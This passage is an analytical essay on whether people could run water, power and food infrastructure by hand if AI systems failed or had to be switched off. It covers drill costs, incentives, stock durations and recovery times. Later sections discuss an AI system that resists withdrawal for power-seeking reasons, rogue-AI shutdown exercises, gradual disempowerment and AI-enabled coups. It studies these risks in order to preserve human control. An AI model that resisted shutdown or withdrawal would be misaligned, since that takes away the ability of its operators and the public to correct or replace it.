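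For a small water works, ordinary breakdowns are a stronger reason than attacks to practice running the plant by hand. Drills for two operators cost $6,400 a year. If the town needs them to run the plant by hand once in 20 years, the drills pay for themselves if they prevent $128,000 of damage each time, or about $75 per resident in a town of 1,700. If the drills were only for attacks like those of July 2026, which reached fewer than one water system in a thousand, they would have to prevent more than $6 million of damage each time.

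### The objection that it costs too much

Richard Forno, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, objected in May 2026 that systems able to keep running without a break in service when disconnected are so expensive to build that many operators will not pay for them. ComplexDiscovery quotes him as saying that this needs "a ton of resources on hot standby", meaning duplicate equipment that is switched on and ready to take over.

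Forno is probably right about a transition that customers would never notice, but CI Fortify asks for less, because it lets an operator set a lower service target for the emergency. The cost of a reduced service depends on which sites the operator includes. Drilling the staff of the 4,000 largest water systems, which supply four-fifths of the people served, would cost about $380 million a year, or roughly $1.50 per person. Drilling staff at the other 46,000 systems would cost about three times as much per person. A grid company could begin with the 20 substations on its restart path, and drilling 100 people for them would cost $320,000 a year.

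Small utilities can share crews. Ten towns that each drill two people pay a total of $64,000 a year, while a shared crew of four costs $12,800. Sharing works when breakdowns affect one town at a time, but it fails in the situation CI Fortify is meant for, when attackers hit many towns at once, as they did in Minnesota. Towns could share with a distant state instead, but the response would be slower.

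Conventional automation is often a cheaper fallback than people. A water works that uses an AI system to choose its chemical dose can keep the old fixed program in the controller and switch back to it. If an engineer spends 100 hours a year updating and testing that program, it costs about $8,000 a year, half as much as drilling the five people needed for one post. The program also works at night, reacts at once and doesn't lose skills as people do. But it runs on the same controllers and electricity as everything else, so it doesn't help if an attacker has damaged the controllers. Its cost is also tempting to cut, because for years at a time the company appears to be paying for two systems and using one.

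### Who would pay, and why one firm pays too little

Electricity customers already pay for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a total shutdown. In Britain they pay through balancing charges, and final consumers have paid all of these since April 2023, when generators stopped paying a share. Water customers would presumably pay for drills through their bills too, if regulators allowed it. Public funding has been small so far. New York's $2.5 million for water and sewage systems is for cyber security upgrades, and if the state spent it all on drills instead, it would cover only about 780 operators for one year.

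A firm left to itself will usually spend too little on keeping the ability to run by hand, because most of the loss from an outage falls on other people. Wholesale power in PJM averaged about $83 per MWh in 2025, including transmission costs. That is roughly the most the industry loses in sales for each MWh it fails to deliver, and the industry also saves some fuel. Customers lose 13 to 26 times as much, based on the Chilean card-payment values.

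Suppose a grid company can drill its reserve for $1.6 million a year, and the drills would prevent $600 million in losses from a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected benefit is $6 million a year, well above the cost of the drills. But if the company would bear only $30 million of the loss, its own expected benefit is $300,000 a year, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will cancel the drills.

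Other incentives discourage spending on manual operation. A town may spend less because it expects its neighbours to send operators. Customers can't see whether a utility's staff could run the plant by hand, so they can't reward utilities that train for it. Regulated utilities in many places earn a return on the equipment they buy but only recover what they spend on wages, which gives them more reason to buy a generator than to train a crew. A manager who cuts drills saves money this year, and the automation will probably fail under a later manager.

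The argument is weaker for food companies. United Natural Foods bore much of its own loss, as Norsk Hydro did, so such firms already have good reason to prepare. When one wholesaler fails, shops can buy some food from another. But firms would still prepare too little for a failure that stopped several wholesalers at once, because no firm's accounts include the harm done when shops have nobody else to buy from.

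A regulator can make a company take its customers' losses into account by fining it for long failures, requiring drills, or paying for the ability directly. Black start uses the last method, with a contract, a fee and a test. NESO's *Restoration Services Voluntary Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) describes a planned market in which providers would bid for contracts of at least five years and earn a fee for every half-hour they are available. NESO would stop paying separately towards construction, so bidders would have to include those costs in the fee and bear the risk of misjudging them.

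A government could pay a water utility for each year in which an ordinary night shift met the plant's emergency target by hand. The fee would have to cover the drills and some of the risk of running them. The scheme would also need an inspector in the plant at night, because a utility that graded its own test would have an incentive to pass itself.

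## Could people take back infrastructure that AI systems run?

In nearly every failure so far, people lost conventional automation and then repaired it or worked around it. An AI system that had run a grid or a waterworks for years would be harder to replace. By then it might have taken over the decisions, programming and physical work that people would have to do themselves if it failed.

### Four stages of handover

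| Stage | What AI systems do | Fallback that remains | Skills that fade or disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecast demand, flag a failing pump, recommend a dose | Conventional control and the operators' judgement | Estimating without help |
| Setting targets | Choose setpoints, which conventional controllers carry out | Fixed setpoints, older software, local control | Choosing a setpoint and noticing a wrong one |
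| Maintaining the software | Write, test and update the control programs | Hand switches and old copies of the programs | Reading and repairing control programs |
| Field work | Operate, inspect and repair equipment with robots | Whatever people can still reach and turn | Switching, repair, knowledge of each site |

Removing an AI system that only gives advice reduces accuracy somewhat, but the controllers work as before. Removing one that sets targets takes more thought. Suppose the AI has set a controller to hold a tank at four metres overnight and three in the morning. If staff switch the AI off, the controller keeps to the last target, but within hours somebody has to choose a new one, and that person needs to know why three metres was right.

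A plant whose software an AI system maintains still looks conventional because its controllers follow fixed rules, but nobody on the staff wrote or has read those rules. If the utility switches the AI system off, the plant keeps running at first. The next time a fault occurs or the utility adds a pump, nobody can safely edit the program. Staff who have stopped trusting the AI system can't trust the programs it wrote either, so they may have to run the plant from the hand switches immediately.

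Robots would take away the fallback of sending people out, which Ukraine's distribution companies, Plymouth and Transelec all used. Engineers would also have less reason to give new pumping stations the handwheels, lighting and walkways that people need.

Utilities already use AI for advice, and the American power companies that use it in dispatch are at or close to the target-setting stage. Software maintenance may not be far behind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. The paper also mentions agents that wiped companies' code.

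The programs in a small water works are short compared with the software that AI agents now write, so limits on their ability won't delay this stage for long. Proving that the code is safe on real pumps will take longer. Utilities keep controllers for many years, but an AI system can reprogram existing ones, so a willing utility could probably reach this stage within a few years.

Automating field work is further off. Robots under AI control can repeat a familiar job in a factory, but a flooded pumping station at night is a much harder place to work. Cleaning one filter by hand involves at least seven operations. A robot that got each one right 95% of the time would complete the whole sequence only 70% of the time. To complete 99 cleanings in 100, it would need to get each one right more than 99.8% of the time.

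### How long stocks last

After a switch-off, people live partly on what is in store until they can restore supply:

days the stock lasts = days of normal use in store / (share of normal use people need − share still arriving)

Water stocks are the smallest. *Designed storage capacity of potable service reservoirs to maintain supply*, a post by Baker, a policy manager at the British company Northumbrian Water, proposes a minimum of 24 hours of available supply for customers. That is only one company's draft standard, but Richmond's stored water lasted less than half as long. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, part of the British government's risk register, expects companies in England to provide another supply within 24 hours, using tankers or help from other companies. The plan assumes a regional failure, so it would not work if every region switched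 off its AI systems in the same week.

The best official figure for food stocks covers food kept at home. In a 2025 government survey, 66% of British respondents said they had about three days of food that needed no cooking, according to the National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry*. Shops and warehouses hold more, but the *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* describes many food businesses as keeping low stocks and relying on just-in-time deliveries. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) does not give the number of days that shop and warehouse stocks would last. The table below assumes seven days, in addition to the three at home.

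Oil stocks are much larger. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They drew heavily on these stocks in 2026, after the war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted exports from the Gulf. By June, stocks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were at their lowest since December 1990, according to Xinhua's *IEA says OECD oil stocks fall to lowest since 1990* (2026). World stocks had been falling by 3.8 million barrels a day, less than 4% of world demand, so even that crisis was far from a complete stop in supply.

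Fuel stocks rose again in October, but Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that the IEA expects countries to release emergency diesel faster over the coming months. Lorries and most standby generators burn diesel, so a country that lost its automation this winter would need diesel more than any other fuel and have less of it than usual.

| Stock | Days of normal use in store | Share of normal use people need (assumed) | Lasts if nothing arrives | Lasts if half the normal supply arrives |
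|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated water | 1 | 60% | 1.7 days | 10 days |
| Food | 10 | 80% | 12.5 days | 33 days |
| Oil, for a country that imports all of it | 90 | 70% | About 130 days | 450 days |

These are averages, and a third of British households have less than the three days. Grids store too little electricity for a useful entry in the table. A grid failure also shrinks the other stocks, because pumps stop and chilled food spoils. The National Audit Office notes that the government's risk register lists a national power outage among the unlikely events that could make the food supply chain fail.

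### How long recovery takes

If an AI system only advises staff, they can manage without it within hours. If it has been setting targets and the utility has kept its old control program, reloading that program might take hours or a few days. Without the old program, recovery might take about as long as it did at Arkansas City (87 days) or Norsk Hydro (weeks to months), and both had outside help.

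Rebuilding software that only an AI system has maintained would take longer. Suppose a large water works has 50 controllers, and an engineer needs two weeks per controller to work out what its program does, rewrite it and test it. That is 100 weeks of work for one engineer, or 20 weeks for a team of five. If all 4,000 large American water systems had to do it at once, 10,000 engineers would need 40 weeks.

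Replacing robots takes longest because people have to learn the work. Suppose a grid company needs 400 people to run its substations and has 20 employees who still know how to run them. If each skilled person can train four others in six months, the company has 100 skilled people after six months and 500 after a year. If it starts with four skilled people, it needs 18 months. If it starts with none, it has to relearn the work from manuals and by trial and error, as the makers of Fogbank did.

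| Stage at the time of the switch-off | Rough time to restore human control | Stocks that run out first if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Hours | None |
| Setting targets, old program kept | Hours to days | Possibly water |
| Setting targets, old program gone | Weeks to months | Water and food |
| Maintaining the software | About 5 months | Water, food and, narrowly, oil |
| Field work | 12 to 18 months | All three |

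Larger stocks help less than better hand operation. If hand operation provides half the normal water supply and people need 60%, a second day of storage adds ten days. If it provides 60%, the stock never runs down, and engineers can take five months to rebuild the software. This is why the emergency service target matters so much, and why a works needs hand switches even if engineers could rebuild its programs.

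The comparison also assumes that people have to switch off the AI system all at once. If the system works and its owner just wants to stop using it, staff can take over one site at a time and train crews while the system runs the rest. Withdrawal then takes money and time. The comparison matters when people no longer trust the system, when its supplier has disappeared, or when it fails everywhere at the same time.

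### When switching off costs too much

Some AI safety researchers worry that societies could become so dependent on AI that they can no longer do without it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this *enfeeblement*. In this scenario, people lose know-how as they delegate more important functions to machines, until humanity depends on them completely and can no longer govern itself. Organisations give up control voluntarily to keep pace with others, displaced workers struggle to return to work, and people have little reason to learn the skills that machines have taken over.

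The same paper has a formula that shows where manual fallback fits:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

This is a way of thinking about risk that no one could actually calculate, but it implies that a society that loses half its ability to cope doubles its risk, even if its AI systems become no more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika classify enfeeblement as a speculative hazard and offer no measurements of it. The studies of pilots, plant operators and programmers support parts of the mechanism, but only for particular skills.

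*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work in them. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose influence even if no AI system ever seizes power. In the extreme case, the economy might no longer maintain the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive.

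The part of their argument that applies most directly to control rooms is *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms stop training people for a task, and young people stop choosing it, once they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks that AI will run the grid in ten years has little reason to become a grid operator, so manual skill could start to disappear before the AI arrives. The loss could therefore be faster than the estimates based on retirement rates suggest.

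Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose out to competitors. This seems less true of infrastructure. A town's water utility has no competitors, so a regulator can require it to keep trained crews without putting it out of business. Pressure to cut those crews would come through bills and city budgets, which would make it slower and easier for voters to resist.

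*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Infrastructure has plenty of interruptions, and a utility may learn from each one what its staff can no longer do. Washington's Metrorail went back to manual driving for 15 years after a crash, which was possible because every train still had a driver in the cab. Interruptions are therefore most useful early, while there are still people who can take over.

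RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most drastic kind of switch-off, shutting down the internet in response to an AI system that is already out of control. Industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control all depend on the internet, and a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm, though Vermeer does not estimate the cost. The harm to people would depend on which functions stopped and for how long.

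In four RAND exercises in spring 2025, 50 people played senior US officials facing a cyberattack that turned out to come from AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in every exercise doubted whether the United States could shut down all its computer-controlled equipment. They wanted a list of the riskiest systems to disconnect, and they didn't know how the emergency measures would affect the rest of society. Their discussions also suggested a need for manual backups. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercises reveal gaps in planning but provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is.

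Officials can justify switching off a suspect AI system on weaker evidence if crews can run the infrastructure by hand. Suppose an AI system runs a grid the size of Spain's and Portugal's combined, and officials suspect it would do $100 billion of damage if left on. At the higher value for lost electricity, a week without power would cost about $32 billion, so switching off would make sense only if they put the chance of the damage above 32%. If crews could keep half the supply going by hand, the cost would fall to $16 billion and the threshold to 16%. Without trained crews, officials would have to wait until they were much surer, by which time the damage might have started.

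### Ways to keep withdrawal possible

A utility can keep conventional automation underneath its AI systems. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to return to older or manual methods, and warns that failures will be extremely hard to deal with in a system redesigned so that it can't function without AI. The old control program is a cheap fallback while AI systems only advise or set targets. It works less well once AI systems also write the control programs, because the fallback then comes from the same source as the systems it is meant to replace. In that case, the utility would need a frozen copy that its own engineers had written or checked line by line.

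AI might also help workers keep their skills. It could run a realistic simulator for every shift, make up new faults and explain each mistake, which would suit small utilities that can't afford an instructor. The programming experiment and the refresher studies give this some support. But a manager who bought an AI system to save staff time may not want to use that time for training.

An AI system could also record know-how that people never write down. If a system had measured every batch of Fogbank in the 1980s, it might have found that the good batches shared an impurity, but only if someone had thought to measure that impurity. For people to use the records after the AI system failed, they would need to be on paper or on a separate computer, in a form that people can follow.

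Manual operation may be less safe, which is a serious objection. Staff at Tempi and Bad Aibling made fatal mistakes while doing by hand what equipment could have done or was already doing correctly. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than people do, having people do its work every day would lead to more deaths.

That argument counts against running these systems by hand routinely, but much less against keeping manual operation as a fallback. People would take over only when the AI system was off or untrustworthy, so manual operation should be compared with no service or a dangerous one. People can also make up for some of their mistakes by running the systems more slowly, as train drivers do when they have to rely on what they can see ahead.

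### If an AI system resists withdrawal

An AI system might act to stay in operation because doing so helps it pursue its goals, or because somebody has told it to. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that agents in general have an incentive to gain and keep power because it helps them achieve whatever goals they have. There is no public record of an AI system that ran a utility and resisted removal, so it is unclear how much the accidents and outages described so far apply to that case.

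Past emergencies and exercises are a limited guide to taking infrastructure back from an AI system. The closest comparison is the Plum Island exercises, because human attackers, unlike floods and storms, react to what crews do, and there they undid some of the crews' work. But an AI system might have run the grid for ten years, which those attackers had not. It would then know the plant better than the people trying to take it back, and they might depend on it for their readings, messages and work schedules.

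The scale could also differ, because many utilities might use the same AI system and all need help in the same week. Most of the recoveries ended when people got the automation working again, and almost none shows how a country would manage if it had to leave the automation off.

Hand switches wired separately from the controllers, telephones on their own network and paper plans would be useful even if the AI system didn't cooperate. Some participants in RAND's exercises thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into equipment. Existing evidence doesn't show whether these measures would be enough. A utility has to put them in place beforehand, because it can't safely install them through a system it has stopped trusting.

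### Would an autocratic ruler keep human crews?

A government that can run its grid by hand is safer from AI failure, but it depends on the people who know how to do it. In autumn 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. The strikes were only one of the reasons the Shah left the country in January 1979, but they were hard for the government to break because soldiers could occupy an oil field without being able to run it.

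In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that even dictators now depend on other people, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Advanced AI could do that work instead, so a small group could seize or hold power without much cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add that workers and unions lose leverage once an employer can replace them with AI. On this view, an autocrat might see crews trained to run infrastructure by hand as a threat and dismiss them.

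An autocrat also has reasons to keep crews who can run infrastructure by hand. The AI system may fail, or a foreign supplier may switch it off. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who take power with AI have to trust it, because they can't easily also use humans to keep it in check. If the AI system then pursued goals of its own, a ruler without crews would have nobody to take over from it.

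The most likely result may be a compromise. A ruler could keep a small reserve of well-paid, closely watched engineers, perhaps in the army, who practise running the system but don't run it from day to day. They would have leverage only when the AI system failed, because at other times the power would stay on even if they went on strike. It is also much easier to reward or intimidate 500 people than a whole industry.

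Such a reserve would protect the country from a blackout almost as well as a large civilian workforce would. It would do far less to protect the public from its government, because workers can put pressure on a ruler only if the system depends on their daily work. Democracies face a milder version of this choice. A utility that keeps a drilled reserve and lets AI do the routine work can still run by hand if the AI fails, but its staff lose most of their leverage in a strike.
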